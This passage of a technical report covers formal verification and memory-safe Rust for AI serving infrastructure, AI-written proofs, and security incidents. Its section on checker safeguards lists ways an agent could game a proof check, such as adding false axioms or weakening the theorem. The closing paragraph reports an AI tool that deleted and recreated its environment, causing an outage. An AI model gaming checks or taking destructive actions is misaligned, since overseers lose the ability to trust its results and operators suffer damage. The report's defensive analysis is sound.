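A short proof covers this small design for any number of blocks and requests. Suppose that every count is correct and that all requests using a given block come from the same user. Each step preserves both facts, because taking a block affects only an unused one, sharing adds a request from the same user, and ending a request only removes it. A real allocator also evicts old blocks and may move them between machines, which would make a proof much longer and a bounded check more attractive.

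The invariant also forbids sharing blocks between users, which vLLM does by default, so an operator has to decide whether to allow that sharing. A weaker rule could let two users share a block only if both sent the text in it. That would prevent the leak in the table but not the timing leak that comes with shared blocks.

Engineers would still have to check the code. As with ShardStore, they could write a reference allocator that only records the owner of each block. They could then run it and the real allocator on the same random sequences of new requests, cancellations and memory shortages, and compare the results. A tool like PObserve could check the live service's logs for the same violation.

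### Checkpoints, schedulers and autoscalers

Checkpoint storage has much in common with ShardStore. In a large training job, many machines each save part of the model, and one then marks the checkpoint as complete. The main property to check is that a checkpoint marked as complete can be read in full after any crash. A design violates this property if the mark can reach the disk before the last part does. Code that handles such failures deserves particular attention. Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 study which found that mishandled minor errors triggered 92% of the catastrophic failures in the distributed systems it examined.

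For a job scheduler, the obvious safety property is that no GPU belongs to two jobs, and the liveness property is that every waiting job eventually starts. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a framework for training AI agents, has a Kubernetes controller that starts one job for each attempt at a task. The controller provides only "best-effort eventual consistency", so its view of the cluster can be out of date. Model checking could show whether this can lead the controller to start the same attempt twice.

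Autoscalers, which add and remove copies of a model as demand changes, are another candidate for lightweight formal methods. *WVA* (2026) describes one that leaves the number of copies unchanged when it cannot read the current load. Its developers could use TLA+ to check that no combination of lost messages and restarts makes the autoscaler break this rule.

Published examples from AI systems appear to be rare. The closest may be *KUBEDIRECT* (2026), which uses TLA+ to check a faster version of Kubernetes for short-lived cloud programs. It shows that the design eventually runs the requested number of programs if its controllers can communicate for long enough.

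### Overload and deliberate attacks

Some failures break no invariant. Suppose a cluster can answer 100 requests per second and normally receives 80. A brief fault makes requests time out, and client software sends each one three times. The cluster now receives 240 requests per second, so most of them time out and the retries continue after the fault ends. Brooker and Desai call this a metastable failure and count it among the main causes of cloud outages. AWS studies such failures with simulations, but the tools are at an early stage. AI services are probably just as exposed, since a request that times out may already have used a lot of GPU time.

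Lightweight methods protect less well against attackers than full proofs do, because attackers can search for the rare inputs that random tests miss. A design model also covers only what its author included. The allocator model above contains no GPU kernels, so it cannot rule out a kernel that reads past the end of its block. It also would not have prevented Shi and colleagues from replacing vLLM's block lookup itself.

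## Memory-safe languages compared with full proof

Many of the flaws described in earlier sections were memory errors in C or C++, such as those in llama.cpp's file loader. Using a memory-safe language prevents most such errors without a proof. Python and Go manage memory automatically while a program runs, which makes them a poor fit for drivers and operating-system kernels. Rust handles most memory management at compile time, so it can replace C and C++ in drivers and kernels.

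### How Rust excludes memory errors

In Rust, every value has one owner, usually a variable, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through a reference. At any moment, a value may have any number of references that only read it or a single reference that can change it, but never both. No reference may outlive the value. The compiler rejects this program for breaking the borrowing rule:

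```
let mut list = vec![3, 1, 4];
let first = &list[0];        borrows the list for reading
list.push(2);                error: changes the list during the borrow
println!("{}", first);
```

Adding a fourth number may move the list to a larger area of memory and free the old area, which would leave "first" pointing at freed memory. A C++ compiler accepts the equivalent program. Rust's rule resembles the permissions in VerCors, but Rust programmers mostly don't have to write annotations. The same rule prevents data races between threads.

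The Rust compiler usually can't predict whether an array index will be in range, so the program checks the index at run time and stops if it is too large. This turns many buffer overflows into crashes. Researchers have proved that Rust's rules guarantee memory safety, but *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that the compiler has no such proof.

Some necessary operations, such as controlling a device or calling a C library, break the rules. Programmers put them in blocks marked "unsafe", where they can use unchecked pointers but are responsible for using them correctly. The compiler still applies its other checks inside the block. But a mistake there can corrupt memory that safe code relies on, so programmers try to hide unsafe blocks behind small interfaces that callers cannot misuse.

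Even entirely safe Rust can leak a password into a log, accept requests from anyone or wait forever for a lock. In *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (2026), Wallach, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, says timing attacks such as Spectre would also remain a problem. He also mentions a Cloudflare outage in November 2025, which happened when a Rust program tried to use a missing value and stopped.

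### What Android's figures show

Security engineers have said for years that memory errors cause about 70% of serious vulnerabilities in large C and C++ programs such as Windows and Chrome, a figure Wallach takes from a 2023 Microsoft presentation. Android no longer fits this pattern. Its memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). In 2025 they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time (Vander Stoep, *Rust in Android*, 2025).

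Google's approach was to write new code in Rust and leave most of the old code alone. Vander Stoep compares the results:

| Measure | Rust compared with C and C++ |
| --- | --- |
| Memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines | About 0.2, against about 1,000 |
| Rollbacks of medium and large changes | About a quarter as many |
| Time in code review | About 25% less |
| Revisions to changes of similar size | About 20% fewer |

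The flaw density for Rust is based on a single flaw in about 5 million lines, a buffer overflow in the image library CrabbyAVIF. Google fixed it before any public release. Android's memory allocator, which surrounds large blocks of memory with inaccessible pages, would have made it unexploitable anyway. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks.

The comparison mixes old code with new. Researchers have had many more years to find flaws in the C and C++ code, which makes Rust look better than it is. But new code usually has more undiscovered flaws than code that has survived years of testing, so being new should also count against the Rust code. These differences can't explain the whole gap. Even if researchers had found only one in a hundred of the Rust flaws, the true density would be 20 per million lines, one-fiftieth of the density for C and C++.

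The rollback and review figures come from a fairer comparison, because they cover recent changes of similar size by overlapping groups of Google engineers. The comparison is still not an experiment, and engineers may make their most awkward changes in old C++ code, where a rollback is more likely whatever the language.

### Classifying flaws in the serving stack

Python is already memory-safe, so rewriting vLLM's Python code in Rust would add little protection against memory errors. Rewriting the C++ and CUDA code beneath it could add more. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes an attack that used both layers. An error message from vLLM revealed memory addresses, which operating systems randomise to make attacks harder. The attacker then sent a link to a malicious video, which overflowed a buffer in a JPEG 2000 decoder and let the attacker run commands on the server. The decoder belongs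 to a separate native library, so a Rust version of vLLM that called the same library would have had the same overflow.

OSV's *vLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* concerns prompts that users submit as tensors. PyTorch 2.8 stopped checking the integrity of sparse tensors by default. These tensors store only some of their elements, along with each element's position. A false position could make PyTorch write outside the memory allocated for the tensor when expanding it. Safe Rust would have checked the position before writing, although a programmer could have skipped that check too with an unsafe block. In a proof, valid positions would be a precondition of the expansion, and vLLM's developers could not have proved that users' tensors met it without adding a check.

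Other flaws in vLLM are unrelated to memory safety. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) describes a security check written as a Python assertion. Python removes assertions in optimised mode, so a malicious model could run its own code. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025112850* (2025) includes a flaw in which vLLM ignored a setting that forbids running code from a model's repository. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* concerns speculative decoding, in which a fast method proposes several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. Certain combinations of requests produced a token outside the model's vocabulary, which crashed the worker for every user.

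The table below assumes that the Rust code has no unsafe blocks and that the proof's specification includes the relevant rule. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), a study of software for running models locally, describes the first flaw.

| Flaw | Would safe Rust have prevented it? | Would a full proof? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| llama.cpp: number conversion leads to a buffer overflow | Yes | Yes |
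| vLLM: overflow in the video decoder | Yes, in the decoder | Yes, in the decoder |
| vLLM and PyTorch: malformed sparse tensor | Yes, in PyTorch | Yes |
| vLLM: security check disappears in optimised mode | Probably, because Rust keeps ordinary assertions | Yes, if it covers that mode |
| vLLM: error message reveals addresses | No | Yes, if it covers error messages |
| vLLM: setting against remote code ignored | No | Yes |
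| vLLM: invalid token crashes the worker | No | Yes |
| vLLM and SGLang: one request contaminates another | No | Yes |
| vLLM: no authentication by default | No | No, the program works as designed |
| vLLM: response time reveals a shared prompt | No | Not with most specifications |

These examples are not a random sample, so the share of "yes" answers is weak evidence about the stack as a whole. Broader evidence shows a similar pattern in the upper layers. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examines 295 security advisories for packages related to language models. The common weaknesses include code injection, unsafe deserialization and uncontrolled use of resources, much as in other software. Missing authentication is prominent in a subset of 100 advisories studied more closely.

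The column for full proofs also overstates the protection they give, because a developer who forgot that error messages can reveal addresses would probably have left that risk out of the specification too. Rust's guarantee is narrower, but it doesn't depend on anyone anticipating a particular danger.

Image and video decoders seem the best place to start because they are native code that reads untrusted files, and because projects can replace them one at a time. Google has replaced Chromium's parsers for PNG images, JSON and web fonts with Rust versions. Google's *Bringing Rust to the Pixel Baseband* describes the same approach in a phone modem, where engineers added a Rust parser for domain names to the existing firmware.

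### Rust for GPU kernels and drivers

NVIDIA announced CUDA Rust in September 2026, with two ways to write GPU kernels. Programmers can manage threads and memory themselves, as in CUDA C++, or use cuTile Rust, which works on blocks of data called tiles. Each tile has exclusive access to its part of the output, so the compiler can reject some data races. Linuxiac's *NVIDIA Introduces CUDA Rust for Writing GPU Kernels* (2026) notes that many features are still missing and that NVIDIA plans to keep developing the system through 2027 and beyond.

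The safety rules don't seem to slow programs much. Elibol, Roesch and colleagues (2026) report in *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* that cuTile Rust reached 96% of cuBLAS's speed for matrix multiplication on an NVIDIA B200. They also tested Grout, an inference engine built with cuTile Rust, which generated 82 tokens per second with a 32-billion-parameter model, a speed they call competitive with vLLM's. Programmers can turn the rules off in parts of the code when they need more control, so a reviewer would have to look for those parts first.

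Developers are also using Rust to build Nova, a driver for NVIDIA GPUs, within Linux itself. The Chinese technology site 快科技, in *开源GPU驱动再进一步！英伟达Nova大幅更新* (2026), reported in August that code for the Hopper and Blackwell generations had been added. Nova can also have the GPU's firmware create virtual GPUs for virtual machines. Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver* says this keeps little of the driver on the host, where a crash does the most damage. Maldonado (2026), in *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova*, reports that part of the virtual GPU support is due in Linux 7.5 and the rest no earlier than 7.6.

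Tyr, a Rust driver for Arm's Mali GPUs, could run a 3D racing game by late 2025. Almeida (2025) says in *Racing karts on a Rust GPU kernel driver* that it matched the C driver's performance. OSNews' *The future for Tyr* quotes a report that Linux's graphics subsystem was then "about a year away" from refusing new drivers written in C. This rule would not affect AMD's existing driver, which contains millions of lines of C.

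nvdriver, an unofficial driver for NVIDIA GPUs, appeared on November 30. Its developers used AI tools to write it in Rust, and it runs unmodified CUDA and PyTorch programs, according to OpenNET's *Первый выпуск nvdriver, написанного на Rust драйвера для GPU NVIDIA* (2026). On an older data-centre GPU, it beat NVIDIA's driver by almost 27% in one memory test. The result is poor evidence that Rust is faster, because nvdriver also raises the memory's clock speed, which alone increased bandwidth by about 26%.

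A Rust driver could have prevented part of the GPUBreach attack, because safe Rust would have stopped the driver from writing outside its buffers. But Rust does not check whether a page table is correct. The compiler treats a page-table entry as a number, so a driver could map one user's GPU memory into another user's process without breaking any of Rust's rules. Nova, a Rust driver for NVIDIA GPUs, also still depends on NVIDIA's closed firmware.

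### Translating C to Rust automatically

Wallach cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of old code by hand would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 per line. Six teams have been trying to automate the work since June 2025 in a DARPA programme called TRACTOR. Older tools could translate C into Rust, but they filled the result with unsafe blocks. DARPA's *TRACTOR* sets the goal of producing safe Rust as good as a skilled programmer would write.

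Intel's tool for the programme, IDEAS, has a language model translate C into Rust one function or data structure at a time, and has the Rust compiler reject any unsafe code. When tests are available, it links each translated piece with the remaining C code and runs the tests. In *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) tried this on 80 small C projects chosen for difficult uses of memory. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 75 of the translated projects passed all their tests.

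IDEAS also translated a command-line program based on libgit2, a version-control library, without using its tests. It turned about 112,000 lines of C into safe Rust for about $2,500, or roughly two cents per line. The result compiled, but one of its main commands crashed immediately. The translation compared the addresses of two objects where it should have compared their contents, and some file operations were empty placeholders. A developer with an AI assistant repaired that command in eight hours, for another $6.50. The broken version was already memory-safe, which shows that memory safety doesn't guarantee a working program.

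Showing that a translation behaves like the original is probably the harder problem. In Wallach's example, a C program copies a password into an 8-byte buffer. A long input overflows the buffer and overwrites the variable that records whether the password was correct, so the program lets an attacker in. A good translation must not reproduce this behaviour. Intel's tests therefore compare the programs only on inputs for which C defines the result. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes another TRACTOR team that is building a separate tool to guarantee that translations are correct.

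Arvinte and Cornelius point out that code calling assembly or low-level hardware libraries cannot be translated entirely into safe Rust. They recommend combining Rust with memory tagging, in which the processor labels each block of memory and each pointer, and stops the program if a pointer's label differs from that of the memory it accesses. Tagging can also protect C code that nobody has rewritten.

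### Adding proofs to Rust step by step

A team doesn't have to choose between Rust and proofs for good. Verus lets engineers add specifications to ordinary Rust functions, starting with the most important ones. For example, a serving engine might look up a cache block like this:

```
lookup(table, pool, i):
    requires  i < length(table)
    requires  table[i] < length(pool)
    requires  owner[table[i]] = user
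    return pool[table[i]]
```

Even without the "requires" lines, safe Rust prevents reads outside the two arrays, but a bad index stops the program. If every caller satisfies the two length conditions, the program cannot stop here. The ownership condition prevents leaks between users, which Rust alone would allow. The compiler removes these conditions, so an unverified caller could still request another user's block. Engineers therefore need to keep a run-time check wherever unverified code calls verified code.

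Rust's rules also make proofs easier. When a C function changes a value through one pointer, a verifier has to account for any other pointers to the same value. In safe Rust, a reference that can change a value is the only one in use, so Verus can assume everything else stays the same.

Unsafe blocks are a natural target for proofs because the compiler's guarantee depends on them. Many are in Rust's standard library, which nearly every Rust program uses, and a mistake there could undermine programs that contain no unsafe code themselves. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes an effort to check this code with Kani and other tools. Verus' developers have built a verified memory allocator based on mimalloc, a fast allocator from Microsoft. *VerusWeave* (2026), which cites the allocator, is a benchmark for repairing proofs about concurrent Verus programs, a task engineers face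 whenever such code changes.

### Which should come first

The main argument for starting with safe languages is that they can cover more code than proofs can. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates that, without a major AI effort, proofs are feasible only for projects well below 500,000 lines, which rules out PyTorch. Rust's compiler also repeats its checks after every change, while a proof may need repair. Vander Stoep adds that attackers often chain several memory errors to get past other defences, so removing most of these errors strengthens the other defences.

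The argument for starting with proofs is that a single logic error at a critical boundary can expose everything behind it. Several flaws in earlier sections were in Rust programs, including Cranelift, the compiler with the 9.9-severity sandbox escape, and hpke-rs, whose message counter returned to zero. Firecracker, also written in Rust, had a flaw that let a guest make it write outside its memory. AWS wrote its Nitro Isolation Engine in Rust and still proved it correct, because Rust would not prevent the engine from giving one tenant's memory page to another.

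The two positions conflict only when proofs and rewrites compete for the same money and engineers, and *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* acknowledges that it does not compare the return on each. For an AI server, the best order probably depends on the component. Decoders, drivers and tensor libraries are large, and memory errors are among their worst problems, so rewriting them in memory-safe languages should come first. The code that assigns memory pages, holds keys or decides which user owns a cache block is much smaller, and memory safety does not prevent its most dangerous mistakes. Proofs should come first there, even if the code is still in C, as seL4's is.

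## What proofs cost, and how AI-written proofs change it

The choice between safe languages and proofs depends partly on the price of a proof, and that price fell sharply in 2026.

### The price before AI

The seL4 team spent about 20 person-years on its original proof. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), a summary of Kleppmann's essay, gives the proof's length as 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C. At 220 working days a year, 20 person-years is about half a day's work for each line of C. Roughly 11 of those years went into the proof itself, and most of the rest went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse.

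Verified code also takes more work to change. seL4's developers reported in 2009 that one late feature, a single-use permission to answer a message, affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to reverify. The feature broke properties that proofs about the rest of the operating-system kernel relied on.

Early AI tools reduced the labour but still needed an expert. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes theorem proving with Claude Code, Anthropic's then-new coding agent. The agent could complete many complex proof steps by itself, but only with a specialist acting as its "project manager".

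Newer systems need less help. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents one that proves up to 77.6% of seL4's theorems automatically, far more than Isabelle's built-in automatic prover does. People had already found the invariants and divided the proof into theorems, which was probably the hardest part, so the result doesn't mean that AI could have done 77.6% of the original work. The seL4 proofs have also been public for years, so the language model may have seen them in training.

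### Fuzz tests turned into theorems

The largest demonstration so far came in October 2026 from Anthropic and Theorem, a company that builds AI for program verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. All are included in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously tests open-source software with altered and random inputs.

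A fuzz test is a short program that passes any input it receives to a library and checks that nothing goes wrong. The researchers turned existing tests into theorems. For a library that reads JSON files, this might look as follows in simplified notation:

```
test:      doc := parse(input)
           if doc is valid:  text := print(doc)
                             assert that parse(text) succeeds
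           exit normally

theorem:   for every input smaller than 64 MB,
           the compiled test exits normally
```

A fuzzer runs the test on as many inputs as time allows. The theorem covers every possible input, and the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), exiting normally means the program has no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. Some libraries have several tests, so the 123 libraries account for 239 theorems.

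Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq. They apply to the compiled RISC-V instructions, so nobody has to trust the compiler. They total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), about 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

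The work took a few weeks. Even if all 15 people named on Anthropic's post had worked on it full-time, that would be roughly one person-year, plus the cost of running Claude. The comparison with seL4 favors the AI, because the absence of crashes is a much weaker property than functional correctness, and even a JSON library that rejected every file would satisfy the theorem above.

Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. OSS-Fuzz had already tested these libraries heavily, so this is strong evidence that the proofs are useful in addition to testing.

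Two smaller experiments covered more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter in Rust for a subset of Python, with a Verus proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of the language. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on this interpreter and on the standard Python interpreter. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, so up to about 850 programs gave different results. According to OpenNET, these were known edge cases.

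### What the October proofs leave out

The theorems describe a simpler computer than an AI server. Each program runs on a RISC-V processor with one thread, a fixed amount of memory and no dynamic libraries (libraries loaded when a program starts). AI servers mostly have x86 or Arm processors, and vLLM uses many threads and dynamic libraries. The proof would not cover a data race between two threads.

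A theorem also covers only the functions its test calls, and only in the way the test calls them. An application could still cause an overflow by passing the wrong buffer size to a function that the test always uses correctly. Where Claude had to patch a library first, the guarantee applies only to the patched version, so it doesn't cover users of the original until they update.

Claude did not prove every target. Anthropic is publishing specifications for the targets Claude could not prove and the proofs for targets that needed no changes, and has invited others to check the results.

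### Zellic's proof for x86

Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a Lean proof about an x86 program that uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Programs on this common platform are much harder to verify than Anthropic's test programs, which used musl, a much simpler C library.

glibc does a lot of work before a program's own code begins. On x86, a plain C program typically executes about ten times as many different instructions during start-up as one with musl on RISC-V. glibc also picks different versions of basic functions for different processors. One of these is strcmp, which compares two pieces of text and which glibc itself calls during start-up:

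| Version of strcmp | Instructions | Jumps | Return instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| musl on RISC-V | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| glibc on the x86 processor that Zellic used | 316 | 45 | 12 |

The x86 version is longer because it compares many bytes at once. Each jump adds a case to the proof, so even a trivial program needs a substantial proof.

Zellic's theorem covers a program's run from the moment Linux loads it until it exits, including memory allocation, input and output. Every run that reaches the program's main function must end in a specified way. The theorem permits a crash during glibc's start-up, but limits what the program may do before crashing. It assumes a particular processor model and assumes that Linux never refuses a request for memory. It does not yet cover threads or dynamic libraries.

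The project began in mid-September, so this took about six weeks. Much of the difficult work only has to be done once, because later proofs can reuse the model of x86 and the results about glibc's start-up. But a data centre with several generations of processors would run several versions of functions such as strcmp, and each version would need its own proof.

### One person, five weeks

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a much smaller project with a wider range. Working evenings and weekends with ordinary AI subscriptions, Hickey directed five AI agents that produced an application, a compiler, a simple operating system and a RISC-V processor design. He started with empty repositories in July and submitted the chip for manufacture in August. The agents wrote about 22,000 lines of Lean for this stack, and Hickey reviewed none of the proofs.

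The chip was only partly verified in Lean. The first submitted design had 902 flip-flops, the one-bit elements that store a chip's state, and only 288 of them (32%) came from parts that the agents had generated from Lean-checked designs. The agents wrote the rest directly in a hardware language. Automatic equivalence checkers, not Lean, covered the last steps from the hardware description to the circuit.

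Hickey is also an unusual user, since he taught at Caltech and has built a proof system himself. He does not claim that others would get the same result. The project is good evidence that an expert no longer needs a team and several years to build a small verified stack, but weak evidence about a driver with millions of lines or about what an ordinary programmer could do.

His list of errors may be the most useful part. In two weeks of work on the project's mathematics, Lean and the agents' checks on each other caught 255 numbered errors, including wrongly stated theorems, outdated citations and measurements quoted too broadly. No incorrect proof entered the record. Many of the errors he describes were in claims about the work, which a proof checker cannot assess.

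### Repairing a proof after the code changes

A proof refers to details of the code, so it can fail after a change even if the program is still correct. Suppose a proof about compiled code relies on register r1 holding the length of a buffer. If a new version of the compiler puts the length in r3, every step that mentions r1 fails. Proofs about compiled code may therefore need repair each time somebody recompiles the program.

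Proofs that rely on an SMT solver can also break because a small edit sends the solver's automatic search in an unproductive direction until it runs out of time. The Lean FRO slides report that minor code edits broke whole-program proofs with Z3, a leading solver.

AI agents are well suited to repair because the proof assistant reports exactly where a proof fails. A typical repair goes like this:

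1. The proof assistant stops at the first step that no longer works, and lists the known facts and what remains to be proved.
2. The agent changes that step, or adds an intermediate theorem, and runs the check again.
3. The cycle ends when the whole proof passes or the agent reaches a limit on time or cost.

The theorem must stay the same throughout. If the new code violates it, no repair can succeed, but the agent may not be able to tell this case from one where the proof is merely difficult. Hickey's rules require an agent to stop and report failure when its budget runs out, and forbid it from weakening a theorem to make the proof pass.

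Whether this is fast enough depends on the component. vLLM's developers make a change every 70 minutes on average. A team could repair separate parts in parallel, and many changes would not affect any proof. But the repairs could take a lot of compute, since LARK needed over 100 million tokens for each of its PTX proofs. Keeping a cipher verified takes much less compute if it changes only once a year.

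### How checkers guard against invalid proofs

An AI model can write a wrong proof that looks convincing, and no human could review 180 million lines. The proof assistant is the safeguard, because it rejects any invalid step.

An agent under pressure to finish may still find ways around the check:

| Shortcut | Safeguard |
| --- | --- |
| Leave a step unproved or add a false axiom | List everything that the proof assumes |
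| Weaken the theorem or redefine a term in it | Compare the theorem and its definitions with an approved copy |
| Exploit a bug in the checker | Run a second checker that other people wrote independently |

Hickey's project allows only Lean's three standard axioms. It also bans a Lean command that accepts the result of running compiled code as a proof, because a compiler bug could make a false theorem pass. SafeVerify, a tool listed in Lean's package index, compares a compiled file containing the intended theorems with one from the AI and checks that the AI's file proves those theorems. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code enforces a similar rule.

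Bugs in the proof checker have become a greater concern. AI agents may try thousands of strange proofs and keep whatever passes, which weakens Monniaux and Boulmé's argument that people are very unlikely to exploit a Coq bug by accident. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, reports that when a new Lean proof appears, people now discuss the possibility that it exploits a checker bug.

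### Specifications that nobody has read

The main objection to AI-written proofs is that they move the effort elsewhere. A checker can show that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions match the real program or that the theorem is what people wanted. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that specifications and models have become the bottleneck. They work for Runtime Verification, a formal verification company, so they have an interest in experts remaining necessary, but they support the argument with measurements.

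Their clearest example comes from a benchmark called FaithformBench. Researchers gave an AI tool a deliberately false statement: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 5 × 9 = 45. The tool translated the statement into Lean roughly as follows:

```
if x is a natural number and 3^x = 5
then 3^(x+2) = 51
```

No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the condition is never met and the theorem is true. Lean would accept a proof of it. A theorem about a parser could be true but useless in the same way, for example if it applied only to files whose length was both even and odd. Nobody would notice unless they read the conditions.

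Such mistakes are common. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled in Lean, but only 60.5% had the right meaning, so about a third of the translations that compiled were wrong. In another study, AI models wrote flawed specifications for Verus, and AI judges missed a quarter of the flaws.

AI did worse at modeling existing software. Researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ model of how etcd keeps its copies consistent. Kubernetes stores a cluster's state in this database. Claude returned essentially the textbook algorithm, which passed every check but reflected little of etcd's code. Across leading AI models, nearly all such specifications had correct syntax, but their average score for matching the real code was about 46%.

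A true and relevant theorem can also guarantee less than people assume. Ten AI agents built and verified lean-zip, a version of zlib in Lean. The blog kirancodes quotes one of its main theorems, which concerns compressing data and then decompressing the result. Taken alone, a theorem that this returns the original data would also hold for a program that returned every input unchanged. It also would not cover decompressing a file that came from an attacker rather than the compressor.

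Public announcements often drop these distinctions. In October 2025, two companies announced a project to verify "all of the core RV-64 chips" of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. After a bug was found, *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) described the result as strong security properties for certain parts of the system.

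Keles thinks that making proofs easier to produce has also removed an informal safeguard. When a proof took years, readers could reasonably assume that experts had not spent them on a trivial theorem, and other researchers examined the result closely. He guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, far more than experts could examine. He wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the property they proved and everything they trusted.

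### Replies to the objection

One reply is that specifications are much shorter than proofs. The Signal proofs, for example, depend on only about 26,000 trusted lines, though that is still three times the length of seL4's C code. Leip adds that much of the trusted material, such as a model of a processor, is the same for every program, so experts have to examine it only once. This is a good answer for processors and operating systems, which many programs share, but it helps less with a specification for one company's scheduler, which few outsiders will read.

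The specification can also come from something people already trust. In the October study, the theorems came from the libraries' existing tests, so Claude didn't have to decide what each library should do. Theorem's *lf-lean* generates specifications from source code. Its system translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean, and used each original statement to generate a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy. Theorem says this took about two person-days, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. The same approach would suit a translation from C to Rust, or a fast GPU kernel with a simple PyTorch reference. It can't reveal a mistake in the original, and it can't be used for a program that has no trusted earlier version or reference.

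Hickey addresses this by making specifications easier to read. His agents write a simpler statement alongside each full specification, and Lean checks that the full specification implies it. A reader who approves the simple statement may miss some of what the agents proved, but cannot be misled into thinking they proved more. Hickey also writes down his goals in prose before work begins and has agents look for gaps and contradictions in them. The approach still relies on a person who knows what to ask for.

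Tolmach and Klaus also recommend checking the model by differential testing against the real program, much like the testing the October study did for its Python interpreter. They prefer a fixed translator to an AI model for turning code into mathematics, because engineers who find a mistake in one of the translator's rules can correct every translation that used the rule.

The objection matters least when engineers use proofs to find bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise part of Anthropic's software with a couple of short prompts and got 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions. If the formal model was wrong, the worst outcome was a false alarm or a missed bug. An engineer could confirm each bug by running the code, but there is no such simple test for a claim that no bugs remain.

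Correct specifications for each part of an AI server would still not guarantee that the whole server behaves correctly. AWS's hypervisor proofs are in Isabelle, the October proofs are in Rocq and the Signal proofs are in Lean. Each uses its own model of the hardware, and no common tool checks that one layer's guarantees satisfy the next layer's assumptions. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* calls such results "islands of trust" and argues that connecting them is now the most needed work.

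## How much security verified layers add to an AI cluster

Even if every verified component described so far were finished and in use, a sceptic could still doubt that AI companies would be much safer, because attackers choose the easiest way in. That is often a framework that takes commands from anyone, a stolen password, a tampered package from a supplier, or an employee, and rarely a flaw in an operating-system kernel or a hypervisor.

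*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research institute RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from basic social engineering to a military takeover. Verified software helps mainly against those in which an attacker runs unauthorised code or gets around access controls. It does little against bribed staff, stolen credentials, compromised suppliers or a break-in at the data centre. This weakly supports the sceptic's view that verified layers add little security. Actual incidents are better evidence, because a list of methods doesn't show how often attackers use each one.

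### Eight incidents and how they began

Ray is a framework for spreading Python work, including AI training, across many machines. Its job interface runs any command it receives and by default doesn't check who sent it. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been using this interface for about seven months to take over clusters on the public internet. They installed cryptocurrency miners and collected database passwords, cloud credentials and access tokens for AI services. Ray's developers dispute that the missing check is a flaw, since their documentation tells users to run Ray only on a trusted network. In November 2025 Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet.

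A correctness proof for Ray would not have helped, because Ray worked as designed. A verified hypervisor would have confined the attackers to the victim's own virtual machines, but those machines held the credentials. The hypervisor mainly protects the cloud provider's other customers.

Poisoned packages follow a similar pattern. In December 2022 someone uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. PyTorch's experimental "nightly" builds depended on a package of the same name from PyTorch's own index, but the installer downloaded the public one instead. For five days, Linux users who installed a nightly build also got a program that sent the attacker their SSH keys, which give access to other machines. In December 2024 attackers exploited the automated build process of Ultralytics, a computer-vision library, to release versions that mined cryptocurrency.

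The most serious package attack came in March 2026, on LiteLLM, a library that gives programs one interface to many model providers. Attackers obtained the project's publishing credentials and uploaded two malicious versions, which collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and Kubernetes secrets. If the code had enough permissions in a Kubernetes cluster, it also tried to start a privileged container on every machine and install a back door on the host. This required no flaw in Linux, because a privileged container is allowed to change the host. Even a correct proof that Linux isolates ordinary containers would not have prevented it.

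*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a paper about AI-written proofs, cites two other recent cases. In one, the security start-up CodeWall broke into McKinsey's internal AI platform. It found interfaces that required no login, one of which let it insert its own commands into database queries. In the other, an AI tool contributed to an outage at AWS in December 2025. The *Financial Times* reported that the tool had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed an engineer's permissions, which were broader than intended.

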